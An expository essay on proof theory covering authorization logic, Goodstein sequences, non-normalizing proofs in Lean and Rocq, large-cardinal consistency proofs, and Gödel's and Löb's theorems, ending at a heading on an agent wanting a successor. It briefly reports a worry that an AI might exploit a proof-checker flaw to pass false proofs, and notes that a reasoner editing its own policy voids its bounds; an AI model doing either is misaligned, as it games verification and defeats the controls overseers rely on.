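The intuitionistic result is also limited, since it rules out deriving excluded middle but not a reworded version of it. In 1932–33 Gödel and Gentzen independently found a way to translate classical arithmetic into intuitionistic arithmetic, which has the same axioms but no excluded middle. The translation replaces "A or B" with "not both not A and not B", and "some number has the property" with "not every number lacks it". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, intuitionistic arithmetic proves the translation of every classical theorem of arithmetic. Excluded middle becomes ¬(¬p ∧ ¬¬p), which is easy to derive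 because ¬p and ¬¬p together give ⊥ in one step. Since 0 = 1 is its own translation, intuitionistic arithmetic would prove it if classical arithmetic did, so giving up excluded middle does not make arithmetic any safer from contradiction.

### Permissions and other people's statements

Underivability is useful in computer security, where the worrying conclusion is often a permission. Garg and Pfenning (2006), in *Non-Interference in Constructive Authorization Logic*, designed a logic for deciding who may use what. An organisation writes its access policy as a set of statements, and its system grants a request only when someone presents a formal derivation of the permission. The logic adds statements of the form "K says A", where K is a person or organisation. Two rules govern them:

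- From A, infer that K says A, for any K.
- If K says A, then A may serve as an assumption, but only while the goal is itself something that K says.

The restriction to K's own statements prevents us from using what K says to derive plain facts or other parties' statements. For example, we cannot derive "if K says A, then A" when A has no connectives. A cut-free derivation would have to get A from "K says A", but the only rule that opens up "K says A" requires a goal that K says. The goal here is just A, so the attempt fails after one step. If K says ⊥, we can derive that K says anything at all, but for the same reason we cannot use it to derive ⊥ itself or attribute statements to anyone else.

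One of Garg and Pfenning's examples has four hospitals, Ka, Kb, Kc and Kd. The policy of Ka is that Kc and Kd are hospitals, that any party is a hospital if two hospitals say so, that a hospital's word settles who is whose physician, and that physicians may read their patients' records. Kc and Kd each say that Kb is a hospital, and Kb says that Alice is Peter's physician. The derivation of Alice's permission is short:

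1. Two hospitals vouch for Kb, so Ka accepts that Kb is a hospital.
2. Kb is a hospital, so Ka accepts its word that Alice is Peter's physician.
3. Ka therefore says that Alice may read Peter's records.

Suppose that Kb also states directly that Bob may read Peter's records. Garg and Pfenning prove that this has no effect on whom Ka allows to read them. They first list which kinds of statement can lead to which others under the policy. Kb's statements about physicians can lead Ka to accept someone as a physician, which can lead to a permission, but nothing leads from Kb's statements about permissions to Ka's. They then show, by induction on cut-free derivations, that if no chain of such links runs from an assumption to the goal, any goal that can be derived with the assumption can also be derived without it. A program can always decide whether a chain exists, so an administrator could check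 a long policy automatically.

Normal forms also give a simpler theorem about outsiders. If neither the policy nor the request mentions K, and no assumption ranges over all parties, then nothing K says affects whether the request can be derived. A cut-free derivation contains only parts of the policy, the request and K's statement, so it never has a goal of the form "K says …", and K's statement stays closed. The theorem does not apply to the hospitals, because Ka's policy covers any party that two hospitals vouch for, and an outsider could become such a party.

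Garg and Pfenning advise against using "not" in access policies, because verifying that A does not hold may require checking every fact in the system, including those on remote machines. A system whose permissions depend on "not A" might grant access only because it failed to find a proof of A.

### A true statement that Peano arithmetic cannot prove

One might not want a reasoner to derive excluded middle for p or the permission for Bob. But proof theory also finds true statements about whole numbers that Peano arithmetic cannot derive. A well-known one concerns sequences that the logician R. L. Goodstein introduced in 1944. Each sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. Replacing every 2 with 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next number. Replacing every 3 with 4 and subtracting 1 gives the one after that, and so on until the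 number reaches 0. *Accessible Independence Results for Peano Arithmetic* (Kirby and Paris, 1982) uses the example of 266, which is 2⁸ + 2³ + 2, or 2^(2^(2+1)) + 2^(2+1) + 2 with the exponents written out. The next number is 3^(3^(3+1)) + 3^(3+1) + 2, which has 39 digits.

A start at 4 is easier to follow.

| Base | Number | Written in that base | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 3²·2 + 3·2 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
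| 4 | 41 | 4²·2 + 4·2 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 5²·2 + 5·2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 6²·2 + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

The last column replaces the base with ω. Rathjen (2014) explains in *Goodstein's theorem revisited* that this turns every Goodstein sequence into a descending sequence of ordinals below ε0, because changing the base doesn't affect the ordinal and subtracting 1 lowers it. Every descending sequence of ordinals ends, so every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, even though its numbers may grow for a very long time first.

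For any particular starting number, Peano arithmetic proves that the sequence ends, since a finite computation shows it. But it does not prove this for every starting number, because of how long the sequences take. In the run from 4, let B be the base plus 1, so that B is 6 in the fourth row of the table. B doubles each time an ω disappears from the ordinal, so losing two ω's takes it from 6 to 24. Each time an ω² disappears, B becomes B·2^B. Losing the first ω² takes B from 24 to 402,653,184. Losing the second takes it to a number with more than 121 million digits, and the sequence then reaches 0.

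Logicians measure such growth with a series of functions, one for each ordinal. F₀(n) is n + 1. Each next function is the result of applying the previous one n times, starting from n. F₁(n) is therefore 2n and F₂(n) is n·2^n, which are the two operations in the run from 4. Since ω has no immediate predecessor, F_ω(n) is defined as F_n(n), and a similar rule covers later ordinals that have no immediate predecessor.

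A theory's provably total functions are the computable functions for which the theory proves that every input has an output. Cut elimination limits how fast they grow. If a theory proves that for every x there is a suitable y, a derivation with lemmas may not show how large y has to be, but logicians can extract a bound on y from a cut-free derivation, and the derivation's height limits how large that bound can be. The cut-free derivations obtained from Peano arithmetic have heights below ε0. Georg Kreisel classified Peano arithmetic's provably total functions in 1952, and around 1970 Helmut Schwichtenberg and Stan Wainer showed that each grows no faster than some function F_α in the fast-growing hierarchy, with α below ε0. The function that maps each starting number to the length of its Goodstein sequence eventually outgrows all of these.

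Kirby and Paris first proved that Peano arithmetic cannot show that all these sequences end, using structures other than the ordinary whole numbers that satisfy its axioms. *A short proof of two recently discovered independence results* (Cichon, 1983) then gave the argument from growth in three pages. *Goodstein's function* (Caicedo, 2007) expresses the length of the sequences in terms of the functions F_α.

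Goodstein had come close to a similar result forty years earlier. According to Rathjen, Goodstein titled his 1942 manuscript "A note on Gentzen's theorem" and claimed in it that number theory could not prove a statement about his sequences. His version let the base grow by any amount at each step. Bernays, who refereed the paper, objected that the statement concerns arbitrary infinite sequences, which Gentzen's system cannot express, and Goodstein deleted the claim. Rathjen shows that Goodstein could have kept it by restricting the bases to sequences that a simple kind of program generates. By Gentzen's proof, the restricted statement implies that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove. *Mathematical Incompleteness Results in First-Order Peano Arithmetic* (2021) describes another repair, which adds a symbol for an arbitrary function to the language and extends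 Gentzen's proof to cover it.

### What the bounds depend on

Each of these bounds holds for a fixed set of axioms and rules, and adding a premise can remove it. Peano arithmetic proves that every Goodstein sequence ends if induction up to ε0 is added as an axiom. Second-order arithmetic, which adds sets of whole numbers, also proves this, and Gentzen showed in 1943 that it can derive that induction. Stronger theories have limits too. *Goodstein at the Second Threshold* (2026) gives a Goodstein-type statement that is independent of ID₂, a theory that extends arithmetic with sets built by repeated inductive definitions.

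In the hospital example, Ka could add the premise that whatever Kb says is true, which would give Bob his permission. Garg and Pfenning leave such blanket delegation out of their logic because it covers every kind of statement, including kinds the delegating party may not know about. A bound on what an automated reasoner can derive therefore depends on control over its premises. If the reasoner can add axioms or edit the policy, someone has to prove the bound again for the new premises.

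Axioms also make bounds harder to prove. Suppose a theory has the axioms p and p → q. It proves q, but the derivation has to use p, which is not a part of q. Cut elimination cannot remove p, because no rule introduced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two remedies. Logicians can turn simple axioms into rules, here "from p, infer q", and so keep full cut elimination. Or they can remove only the lemmas that are more complex than the axioms. This partial method still works if induction applies only to Σ1 statements. According to the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Proof Theory*, the provably total functions are then the primitive recursive ones, which a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. In full Peano arithmetic, induction covers statements of any complexity, so there is no level of complexity above which all lemmas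 can be removed this way.

None of these results concerns whether the premises are true. If Kb falsely says that Alice is Peter's physician, Ka still derives that she may read his records, and the derivation is correct. The theorem about Kb's statements rules out a permission based only on Kb's claims about permissions, but Kb can still lie about who treats whom. The theorem also assumes that the statement came from Kb. Garg and Pfenning leave verifying this to a separate mechanism, such as digital signatures.

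A bound on derivations also does not control what people do with a conclusion. Once Alice has the records, she can pass them to Bob without breaking any rule of the logic. *First-Order Logic for Flow-Limited Authorization* (Hirsch, Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues, 2020) presents a later system that addresses part of this problem by reasoning about permissions together with policies on where information may flow. Its guarantee covers all the connectives of first-order logic, but it still does not cover what happens when a person reads a record and repeats it aloud.

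## Systems whose proofs do not normalize, and what Lean and Rocq rely on instead

The consistency proof for pure logic and the bounds on automated reasoners both relied on every derivation having a normal form. Naive set theory and Lean's logic each have derivations without one. Naive set theory is inconsistent, but Lean's logic is consistent as long as ZFC stays consistent when we add the assumption that certain very large sets exist. The proof of this doesn't use normal forms.

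### Russell's paradox as a loop

In naive set theory, every condition A(x) defines a set {x | A(x)}, whose elements are the things that satisfy the condition. Natural deduction can express this with two rules:

- **∈ introduction:** from A(t), infer t ∈ {x | A(x)}.
- **∈ elimination:** from t ∈ {x | A(x)}, infer A(t).

These rules match as well as the ones for "and" do, since the elimination rule recovers only what the introduction rule required, but they are still inconsistent. Bertrand Russell's set R contains exactly the sets that are not elements of themselves, so its condition is x ∈ x → ⊥. In the last column below, `in` and `out` mark uses of the two rules.

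| Line | Statement | Reason | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R ∈ R | temporary assumption | x |
| 2 | R ∈ R → ⊥ | ∈ elimination, 1 | out x |
| 3 | ⊥ | → elimination, 2 and 1 | (out x) x |
| 4 | R ∈ R → ⊥ | → introduction, discharging 1 | λx. (out x) x |
| 5 | R ∈ R | ∈ introduction, 4 | in (λx. (out x) x) |
| 6 | ⊥ | → elimination, 4 and 5 | (λx. (out x) x) (in (λx. (out x) x)) |

If d is the program in line 4, the whole derivation is d (in d). Line 4 introduces an implication and line 6 eliminates it. Removing this detour replaces x with "in d" and gives (out (in d)) (in d). This has another detour, because an ∈ elimination directly follows an ∈ introduction. Removing it gives d (in d), the derivation we started with. Dag Prawitz pointed out this loop in 1965, in the same book as his normalization theorem.

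In pure logic, removing detours eventually ends because any new detours are on smaller statements. Here, removing a detour on R ∈ R → ⊥ creates one on R ∈ R, and removing that creates another on R ∈ R → ⊥, because ∈ elimination turns R ∈ R into R ∈ R → ⊥.

Only premise 3 of the consistency argument fails. It is still true that no normal derivation ends in ⊥ without undischarged assumptions, so d could not have had a normal form. Lines 4 and 5 are each normal, so R ∈ R and its negation both have normal derivations. The loop appears only when line 6 combines them.

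### Tennant's criterion

In *Proof and Paradox* (1982), the philosopher Neil Tennant proposed that this behaviour distinguishes a paradox from an ordinary contradiction. If someone assumes both "it is raining" and "it is not raining", they can derive ⊥ in one step, and the derivation is already normal. The derivations of ⊥ in the known paradoxes, including the liar, loop when we try to normalize them. The criterion depends only on the form of a derivation, so it needs no theory of truth or self-reference.

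Marcel Crabbé had already found a loop in Zermelo's set theory, a forerunner of ZFC, in 1974. The theory avoids Russell's paradox by letting a condition pick out only elements of a set that already exists. For any set a, let r be the set of those elements of a that are not elements of themselves. If r is an element of a, Russell's derivation applies to r and gives ⊥. Discharging that assumption proves that r is not an element of a, so no set contains everything. Mathematicians accept this theorem, but its derivation contains the same loop as Russell's and has no normal form. A defender of Tennant can reply that his criterion should apply only to derivations that reach ⊥ without any assumptions, which excludes this one.

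Jan Ekman's example from 1994 is harder to dismiss, because it uses only propositional logic. It replaces the two set rules with two assumptions, f for p → ¬p and g for ¬p → p. The derivation of ⊥ is then d (g d), where d is λx. (f x) x. Removing its one detour gives (f (g d)) (g d), which is normal, so the simplification no longer loops. But this normal derivation goes from ¬p to p by g and straight back to ¬p by f, which looks as wasteful as a detour. If we also remove round trips of this kind, we get d (g d) again, and the loop returns. Whether the contradiction counts as a paradox under Tennant's test therefore depends on which simplifications we allow. Peter Schroeder-Heister and Luca Tranchini replied in 2017 that the test should use only simplifications that preserve the identity of a proof, and that Ekman's does not.

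Crabbé's example matters more than this dispute for judging a proof assistant. Zermelo's set theory has proofs that loop when normalized, but nobody has found a contradiction in it.

### A type of all types

Lean and Rocq do not have the rules of naive set theory, but a new type definition could also introduce Russell's loop. Users define an inductive type by listing its constructors, the basic ways to build its data. The whole numbers, for example, have the constructors `zero` and `succ`. A type D with the single constructor `in : (D → False) → D` would behave exactly like the statement R ∈ R, and d (in d) would be a program of type `False`. Both systems reject such definitions because the new type may not appear to the left of an arrow in the type of a constructor's argument. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) gives a similar forbidden type that would contradict Cantor's theorem that a set always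 has more subsets than elements.

Programs in these systems can take types as input, which creates another danger. Those types need a type of their own, U, and U needs a type too. In 1971 Per Martin-Löf proposed a theory in which U has type U. Girard soon showed that this makes every type nonempty, including `False`, so the theory is inconsistent.

Martin-Löf had a proof that every program in his theory normalizes, which would have implied that the theory was consistent. But the theory was inconsistent, and he had carried out the proof in what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Proof Theory* describes as basically a slight extension of it. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including the false one that all its own programs stop. A normalization proof can therefore be trusted only as far as the theory in which it is carried out.

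The remedy is a hierarchy of universes, in which U0 has type U1, U1 has type U2, and so on. A function type normally belongs to the larger of the universes of its input and output. Lean makes an exception for U0, the universe of propositions, named `Prop`. Under the normal rule, "every whole number is even or odd" would belong to U1, because the type of whole numbers does. Lean instead treats any "for all" statement as a proposition if the part after the "for all" is one. This rule, which logicians call impredicativity, allows a proposition to be about all propositions, including itself.

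### Proofs that never stop reducing

Lean also has proof irrelevance, which means it treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. This is convenient when, for example, a "number below 10" consists of a number and a proof that it is below 10. Users want two such pairs with the number 5 to be equal, even if their proofs differ.

Proof irrelevance is also why Lean generally doesn't let programs extract data from proofs. One proof of "some number is odd" might use 3 and another 5. Because the two proofs count as equal, a program that could extract the number would give 3 = 5. Lean makes exceptions for propositions whose form allows at most one proof, such as equality. If e proves that A equals B, the program `cast A B e x` converts x from type A to type B. When A and B are already the same, it returns x without using e.

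Benjamin Werner, a French logician, conjectured in 2008 that a type theory of this kind normalizes. Abel and Coquand (2019), in *Failure of Normalization in Impredicative Type Theory with Proof-Irrelevant Propositional Equality*, refuted the conjecture with very short programs. One of their examples works with the trivially true proposition T, "for every proposition A, A implies A", and has two parts:

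- `delta` proves T → T. It takes a proof z of T and applies it to the proposition T → T and to the obvious proof of it, `id`. This gives a proof of T → T, which `delta` applies to z.
- `omega` proves T in a roundabout way. Given a proposition A and a proof of it, `omega` could just return that proof. Instead it uses the fact that A and T → T are both true. Lean has an axiom, propositional extensionality, that makes equivalent propositions equal. So `omega` takes `delta`, which proves T → T, and casts it to a proof of A.

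Both proofs are correct, and so is `delta omega`, which proves T. It reduces as follows:

1. By the definition of `delta`, it becomes `omega (T → T) id omega`.
2. By the definition of `omega`, this becomes `cast (T → T) (T → T) e delta omega`, where e is the proof of equality.
3. The cast is between identical propositions, so it returns `delta`, leaving `delta omega`.

Abel and Coquand's other example replaces the axiom with the false hypothesis that all propositions are equal. It loops only when a computer reduces a program that still has that hypothesis as an unknown input. The example with the axiom needs no hypothesis, and the command to reduce it ran forever in Lean 3.4.2.

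Russell's loop was a derivation of ⊥, whereas `delta omega` is a strange proof of something that has an easy proof. Abel and Coquand state that the loop in `delta omega` does not threaten consistency. It does make consistency harder to prove, since premise 3 is false for Lean.

The loop comes from combining proof irrelevance and impredicativity with a cast that ignores the proof of equality. Proof irrelevance alone does not cause it, and *Reduction Free Normalisation for a proof irrelevant type of propositions* (2021) proves normalization for a proof-irrelevant system close to Lean's. Rocq and Agda, another proof assistant, have a separate universe of "strict" propositions with irrelevant proofs, and by default they don't let an equality in that universe be used to cast ordinary data. Gaëtan Gilbert formally proved normalization for the version without impredicativity, and Abel and Coquand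 listed the impredicative version as an open problem. Rocq has an option that lifts the restriction on casts, and Broekhoff (2025), in *Don’t trust, verify*, shows that both of Abel and Coquand's loops run in Rocq when a user turns it on.

The loops can also occur with ordinary data. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean*, a later paper on the project that the slides describe, gives a Lean 4 example in which the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs, loops while comparing a certain number with 1. Such cases cause little trouble in practice, because the kernel has time and depth limits in many places. Carneiro wrote a second checker for Lean that stops after 1,000 nested calls of its main functions, and this limit is high enough to check all of mathlib.

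### An equality test that misses some equalities

When Lean's kernel checks a proof, it repeatedly has to decide whether two expressions are definitionally equal, meaning that they compute to the same result. It accepts a one-word proof of 2 + 2 = 4 because both sides compute to 4. In a system where every expression has a unique normal form, a checker can reduce both expressions to their normal forms and compare them. Lean's definitional equality is undecidable, so no method works in every case.

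Undecidability does not follow from Abel and Coquand's loops. Their loops are in proofs, and a checker can treat two proofs of one proposition as equal without reducing either. The argument for undecidability comes from Mario Carneiro's thesis *The Type Theory of Lean* (2019), which gave the first full account of Lean's logic. It uses accessibility, another proposition from which Lean allows programs to compute data. Given an ordering, x is accessible if everything below x is accessible. Lean uses this notion to justify recursive functions, since a function that only calls itself on smaller inputs must stop if its input is accessible. Broekhoff works through the argument:

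1. Order the whole numbers backwards, so that the numbers "below" n are the ones larger than n. Then 0 is not accessible, because 0, 1, 2 and so on descends forever. A function can still take a supposed proof that 0 is accessible as an input. Call this input a.
2. Choose any computer program M. Define f so that, at n, it calls itself at n + 1 if M is still running after n steps, and otherwise returns 0.
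3. Normally f could not compute anything from a, which is just an unknown. But proof irrelevance makes a equal to the proof that we get by taking a apart and reassembling it, and f can compute with that. The same trick works at every later call.
4. So if M eventually stops, f reaches that point and its value at 0 is definitionally equal to 0. If M never stops, it is not.

A program that decided definitional equality could therefore decide whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. The hypothesis in the first step is false, but a checker cannot skip such cases, because proofs by contradiction also reason from false hypotheses.

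The kernel therefore uses a test that finds many equalities and misses others. *Test "corner-cases/alg-conv-trans-acc"*, one of the Lean Kernel Arena's tests for Lean's checkers, gives an example. The kernel accepts that one expression equals a second, in which an unknown proof has been taken apart and reassembled, and that the second equals a third, to which it reduces. But it rejects a direct claim that the first equals the third, because it would have to find the second expression itself. Searching for such expressions by unfolding the proof would never end in this example. The user can solve the problem by giving the two steps separately.

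As a result, simplifying part of a proof that the kernel accepts can produce one that it rejects. In *What is the subject reduction debate?*, Rute (2022) asked Lean and Coq users how much this matters. One reply quoted the Coq developer Pierre-Marie Pédrot, who considers such failures infuriating and almost impossible to debug. The mathematicians in the thread said they never met such failures outside examples built to cause them. Carneiro said he had come near the problem a few times.

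In all these failures, the kernel rejects something that the logic allows. The equality test is designed to accept only genuine equalities, so a test that misses some can't make `False` provable. A bug that makes the kernel accept too many equalities is dangerous, as happened in 2026 with the cache where it stores them. In Rute's discussion, Arthur Paulino worried that an AI might one day learn to exploit a flaw that lets false proofs through, but undecidability and looping proofs are not such flaws.

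### Sets in place of normal forms

Since normal forms are not available, logicians prove Lean's logic consistent by giving its expressions a meaning in set theory. Werner built a model of this kind in *Sets in Types, Types in Sets* (1997), for the Calculus of Inductive Constructions, the type theory behind Coq, and Carneiro's thesis adapted the approach to Lean. The model translates each kind of expression:

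| In the type theory | In the model |
|---|---|
| a true proposition | a set with one element, • |
| a false proposition, such as `False` | the empty set |
| any proof | • |
| the type of functions from A to B | the set of all functions from A's set to B's set |
| a universe above `Prop` | a very large set of sets |

The proof then goes through the rules one at a time, showing that if a program has a type according to the rules, the program's set is an element of the type's set, and that definitionally equal expressions have the same set. The set for a program of type `False` would have to be an element of the empty set, so no such program exists. The same kind of argument showed that the toy system of even numbers was sound, because each of its rules led from truths to truths.

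The argument does not depend on whether programs terminate. In the model, `delta omega` is • before reduction and after every step. The argument holds even though definitional equality is undecidable, because it only requires equal expressions to have equal meanings, not a way to determine which expressions are equal.

The universes in the model must be very large. If A and B belong to a universe, the set of all functions between them must belong to it too. Since `Prop` has two elements in the model, functions from A to `Prop` correspond to subsets of A, so for each set in the universe, the universe must also contain a larger one. It must also contain combinations of whole families of its sets. Werner notes that a set closed under these operations requires an inaccessible cardinal. An uncountable cardinal κ is inaccessible if every set smaller than κ has fewer than κ subsets, and combining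 fewer than κ sets that are each smaller than κ never gives a set of size κ. If we start with the empty set and take the set of all subsets κ times, collecting what we have at each limit, we get a set called V_κ, in which all the axioms of ZFC hold. Werner used such sets as the universes.

He also translated in the opposite direction, following work by Peter Aczel. A set becomes a tree with one branch for each of its elements, and each branch is itself such a tree. Two trees count as the same set if every branch of one matches some branch of the other. With excluded middle and axioms of choice added to the type theory, the axioms of ZFC hold for these trees, and each further universe provides another inaccessible cardinal. The two translations place the theories in a ladder. If ZFC with n + 1 inaccessible cardinals is consistent, so is the type theory with n + 2 universes, and if that is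 consistent, so is ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals. (In 1997 Werner had checked most of the second translation in Coq, but only anticipated the part about inaccessible cardinals.)

### The exact assumption behind Lean

Lean has infinitely many universes, but any single derivation mentions only finitely many of them, so a finite number of inaccessible cardinals is enough to interpret it. To prove Lean consistent, Carneiro's thesis therefore assumes the consistency of ZFC plus, for each whole number n, the axiom "there are at least n inaccessible cardinals". This is slightly weaker than assuming the consistency of ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. His slides first state the assumption loosely as "ZFC with ω inaccessibles" and then correct it to the list of axioms.

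The single axiom "there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals" is stronger than the whole list. If it holds, then for each n there is an inaccessible cardinal κ with exactly n others below it, and V_κ satisfies ZFC plus "there are at least n". A contradiction derived from the list would use only finitely many of its axioms, so it would follow from ZFC plus "there are at least n" for some n. This is impossible because V_κ satisfies those axioms. The single axiom, together with ZFC, therefore proves that the list is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, the list cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so it doesn't imply the single axiom.

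No weaker list would suffice. Lean can build Werner's trees in each of its universes, so for every n it contains a model of ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals. Therefore, if Lean is consistent, the list is too.

A sceptic might hope to assume less by giving up the axiom of choice, which Werner used to encode ZFC. Werner left open how far it was needed. The crucial case is the axiom of Replacement, which says that if a relation assigns exactly one set y to each element x of a set s, then those y form a set. To build the tree for that set, Lean needs a function that produces y from x. Choice provides this function, but a proof that exactly one y exists does not, since programs generally can't extract data from proofs. Without choice, it was natural to expect a theory not much stronger than Zermelo's, which lacks Replacement.

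Carneiro (2026), in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, shows that Lean's type theory, with two universes above `Prop` and no axioms, can prove from excluded middle that ZF (ZFC without choice) is consistent. The proof uses the exception for accessibility that also makes definitional equality undecidable. A recursive program on accessibility proofs can take a proposition that describes a suitable tree and return, as data, the ordinal that the tree describes. If Lean can describe such a tree for every ordinal, it can carry out Replacement, and Werner-style trees are a model of ZF. If the description fails at some ordinal ρ, then the stage V_ρ is a model of ZF. Carneiro formalized the argument in about 2,000 lines, and Lean's axiom check lists none for the theorem. By Gödel's second theorem, ZF, if consistent, therefore cannot prove that this part of Lean is consistent, even with choice removed from Lean.

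### Gaps in the proof

Carneiro later found an error in his thesis's proof of unique typing while formalizing it. Unique typing means that any two types of the same expression are definitionally equal. The model used this property to identify proofs, which it translates differently from other programs. The faulty proof sorted derivations into levels to avoid a circular argument. It required the result of substituting a level-j expression into a level-i one to have the higher of the two levels, but the result can have level i + j.

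Unique typing is now a conjecture. Carneiro still believes it, and writes that the consistency result still holds because there are other ways to build the model that do not need it. Broekhoff adds that using one of these would change the proof significantly. The conjecture matters more for the correctness of the kernel, because some of the kernel's shortcuts depend on it.

The thesis also describes an older version of Lean. Lean 4 added nested inductive types, which use themselves inside other types such as lists, and a rule that a record equals the record rebuilt from its own fields. Carneiro writes that the 2019 proof therefore no longer applies directly, although work by Sebastian Ullrich covers some of the changes. *Global Choice without Excluded Middle in Dependent Type Theory* (2026) lists the same additions for version 4.33.1 and states that most of the new inductive types can probably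 be reduced to ones the older theory already has. Nobody has found a contradiction in these additions, but relying on the published proof for current Lean means assuming that the remaining differences are harmless.

Rocq's logic has also grown since Werner's 1997 model, and logicians have built models for larger parts of it. The forum thread *Does proof of coq consistency need axiom of choice?* compares two of them. Gyesik Lee and Werner worked in ZF with suitable large cardinals in 2011, while Amin Timany used ZFC in his doctoral thesis and wrote that he could not see how Lee and Werner had avoided choice. In Rute's 2022 discussion, Carneiro still described the soundness of Coq's full theory as an open question. MetaRocq, a project to verify Rocq's checker in Rocq itself, assumes that Rocq's programs normalize, an assumption Lean's set model does not need.

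Isabelle/HOL requires much weaker assumptions. It uses higher-order logic, which builds its types from truth values and one infinite type by forming function types and taking nonempty subsets of existing types. Andrew Pitts described the standard model, in which each type is a nonempty set and each theorem evaluates to "true". All the sets the model needs appear in the set hierarchy before stage V_(ω+ω), so ZFC proves the logic consistent without inaccessible cardinals. Isabelle's definitions needed a separate consistency proof, because users may give one symbol different definitions for different types, and this could interact with definitions of new types to produce a contradiction. Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu proved in 2015 that the combination is consistent if no two definitions overlap and no chain of dependencies between definitions, through types or symbols, goes on forever.

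### The same theorems about numbers

The two translations between Lean and set theory show that if one is consistent, so is the other. Two theories related in this way can still prove different statements about whole numbers, as the example of ZFC plus "ZFC is inconsistent" showed. Bresolin and Mamino's theorem rules out such differences between Lean and set theory for every statement of second-order arithmetic.

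Suppose that set theory proves such a statement φ.

1. The proof uses only some number n of inaccessible cardinals.
2. Lean contains a model of ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals, made of Werner's trees, and so proves that φ is true in that model.
3. The model has its own version of the whole numbers, built from trees. Lean proves that these match its ordinary type `Nat` one for one, with the same addition and multiplication, and that the sets of numbers match too.
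4. So Lean proves φ for its ordinary numbers.

Now suppose that Lean proves φ. Set theory with enough inaccessible cardinals contains Carneiro's model of Lean, so φ is true in that model. The model's numbers match the whole numbers of set theory, and its sets of numbers match all sets of whole numbers, so this set theory also proves φ. Bresolin and Mamino used Lean 4 to formalize the argument from set theory to Lean, but the argument from Lean to set theory is only on paper.

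A consistency result alone does not show that the numbers in set theory match those in Lean. Lean can also build a model of ZFC in which "ZFC is inconsistent" holds. The model's "whole numbers" include extra ones, and in the model, one of these encodes a derivation of 0 = 1. A statement that holds in such a model may be false of the numbers in `Nat`. Bresolin and Mamino therefore insist on the translations that mathematicians actually use, which match `Nat` with the usual set-theoretic numbers, so that the statement a user reads in Lean is the one that set theory proves.

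The paper describes its set theory as ZFC plus "there are infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals", but the theorem holds only if this means a list of axioms, one for each whole number n, saying that at least n such cardinals exist. With the stronger single axiom that infinitely many exist, set theory would prove that Lean's logic is consistent. That is a statement about whole numbers that Lean can't prove unless Lean is inconsistent, so the two systems would no longer have the same theorems about whole numbers.

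The theorem covers statements about real numbers, continuous functions and most of the sets of reals in everyday mathematics, because sets of whole numbers can encode all of these. It does not cover statements about all functions from real numbers to real numbers, which second-order arithmetic cannot express. The proof also implies that a program could translate Lean's proofs of the covered statements into proofs in Isabelle/ZF, a version of Isabelle based on set theory, where a separate kernel could check them. Somebody would first have to formalize Carneiro's model in Isabelle/ZF, and Bresolin and Mamino leave open whether the resulting translator would be practical.

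## Why a reasoner cannot certify its own consistency

The consistency proof for Peano arithmetic assumed induction up to ε0, and the one for Lean assumed the consistency of set theory with very large sets. Neither system can prove the assumption used in its consistency proof. Such an assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent theory with a modest amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. This is a problem for any reasoner trying to rely on conclusions it has not reached yet.

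### Gödel's second theorem

Let T be a theory whose axioms a program can recognise. Write □A for the arithmetical statement "some number encodes a derivation of A in T". The statement Con(T), that T is consistent, is then ¬□⊥, where 0 = 1 can serve as ⊥. The second incompleteness theorem states that if T is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, T does not prove Con(T). Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, gives the three conditions on □ that the usual proof needs:

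- **D1.** If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- **D2.** T proves that if □(A → B) and □A, then □B.
- **D3.** T proves □A → □□A.

D1 holds because T can check any particular derivation by calculation. D2 holds because two derivations can be joined into one. D3 is D1 carried out inside T, and it can fail in very weak theories such as Robinson arithmetic.

Gödel's proof uses a sentence G that T proves equivalent to ¬□G, meaning "G is not provable in T". If T proved G, it would prove □G by D1, and it would also prove ¬□G, so T would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore does not prove G. T can reproduce this argument using D2 and D3, so it proves Con(T) → ¬□G, and hence Con(T) → G. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G and so be inconsistent.

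The theorem depends on how Con(T) expresses consistency. The logician J. B. Rosser counted a derivation of A only if no earlier derivation proves "not A". Many theories prove that they have no derivation of 0 = 1 in Rosser's sense. But the philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck pointed out in a 2019 mailing-list discussion, *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, that weak theories also prove this about some inconsistent theories. They can do so whenever the inconsistent theory's first derivation of 0 ≠ 1 comes before its first derivation of 0 = 1.

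The example of Martin-Löf's normalization proof shows that a theory's proof of its own consistency is poor evidence that the theory is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a more serious obstacle when a reasoner needs the consistency of its theory T, written Con(T), or a similar statement as a premise.

### Löb's theorem

One such premise is "if P is provable, then P is true", or □P → P. Martin Löb's 1955 theorem, as stated in the survey *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020), is that if □ satisfies D1 to D3 and T proves □P → P, then T proves P. So T can prove this premise only when it already proves P, which makes the premise useless.

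Suppose T proves □P → P. The method that produced G also produces a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → P, meaning "if L is provable, then P".

1. T proves L → (□L → P), which is half of the equivalence.
2. By D1, T proves □(L → (□L → P)).
3. By D2, used twice, T proves □L → (□□L → □P).
4. By D3, T proves □L → □□L.
5. From steps 3 and 4, T proves □L → □P.
6. T proves □P → P by assumption, so it proves □L → P.
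7. That is the other side of the equivalence, so T proves L.
8. By D1, T proves □L.
9. From steps 6 and 8, T proves P.

If P is ⊥, then □P → P is Con(T), so by Löb's theorem, if T proves Con(T), it also proves ⊥. The second incompleteness theorem is therefore a special case of Löb's theorem.

### An agent that wants a successor

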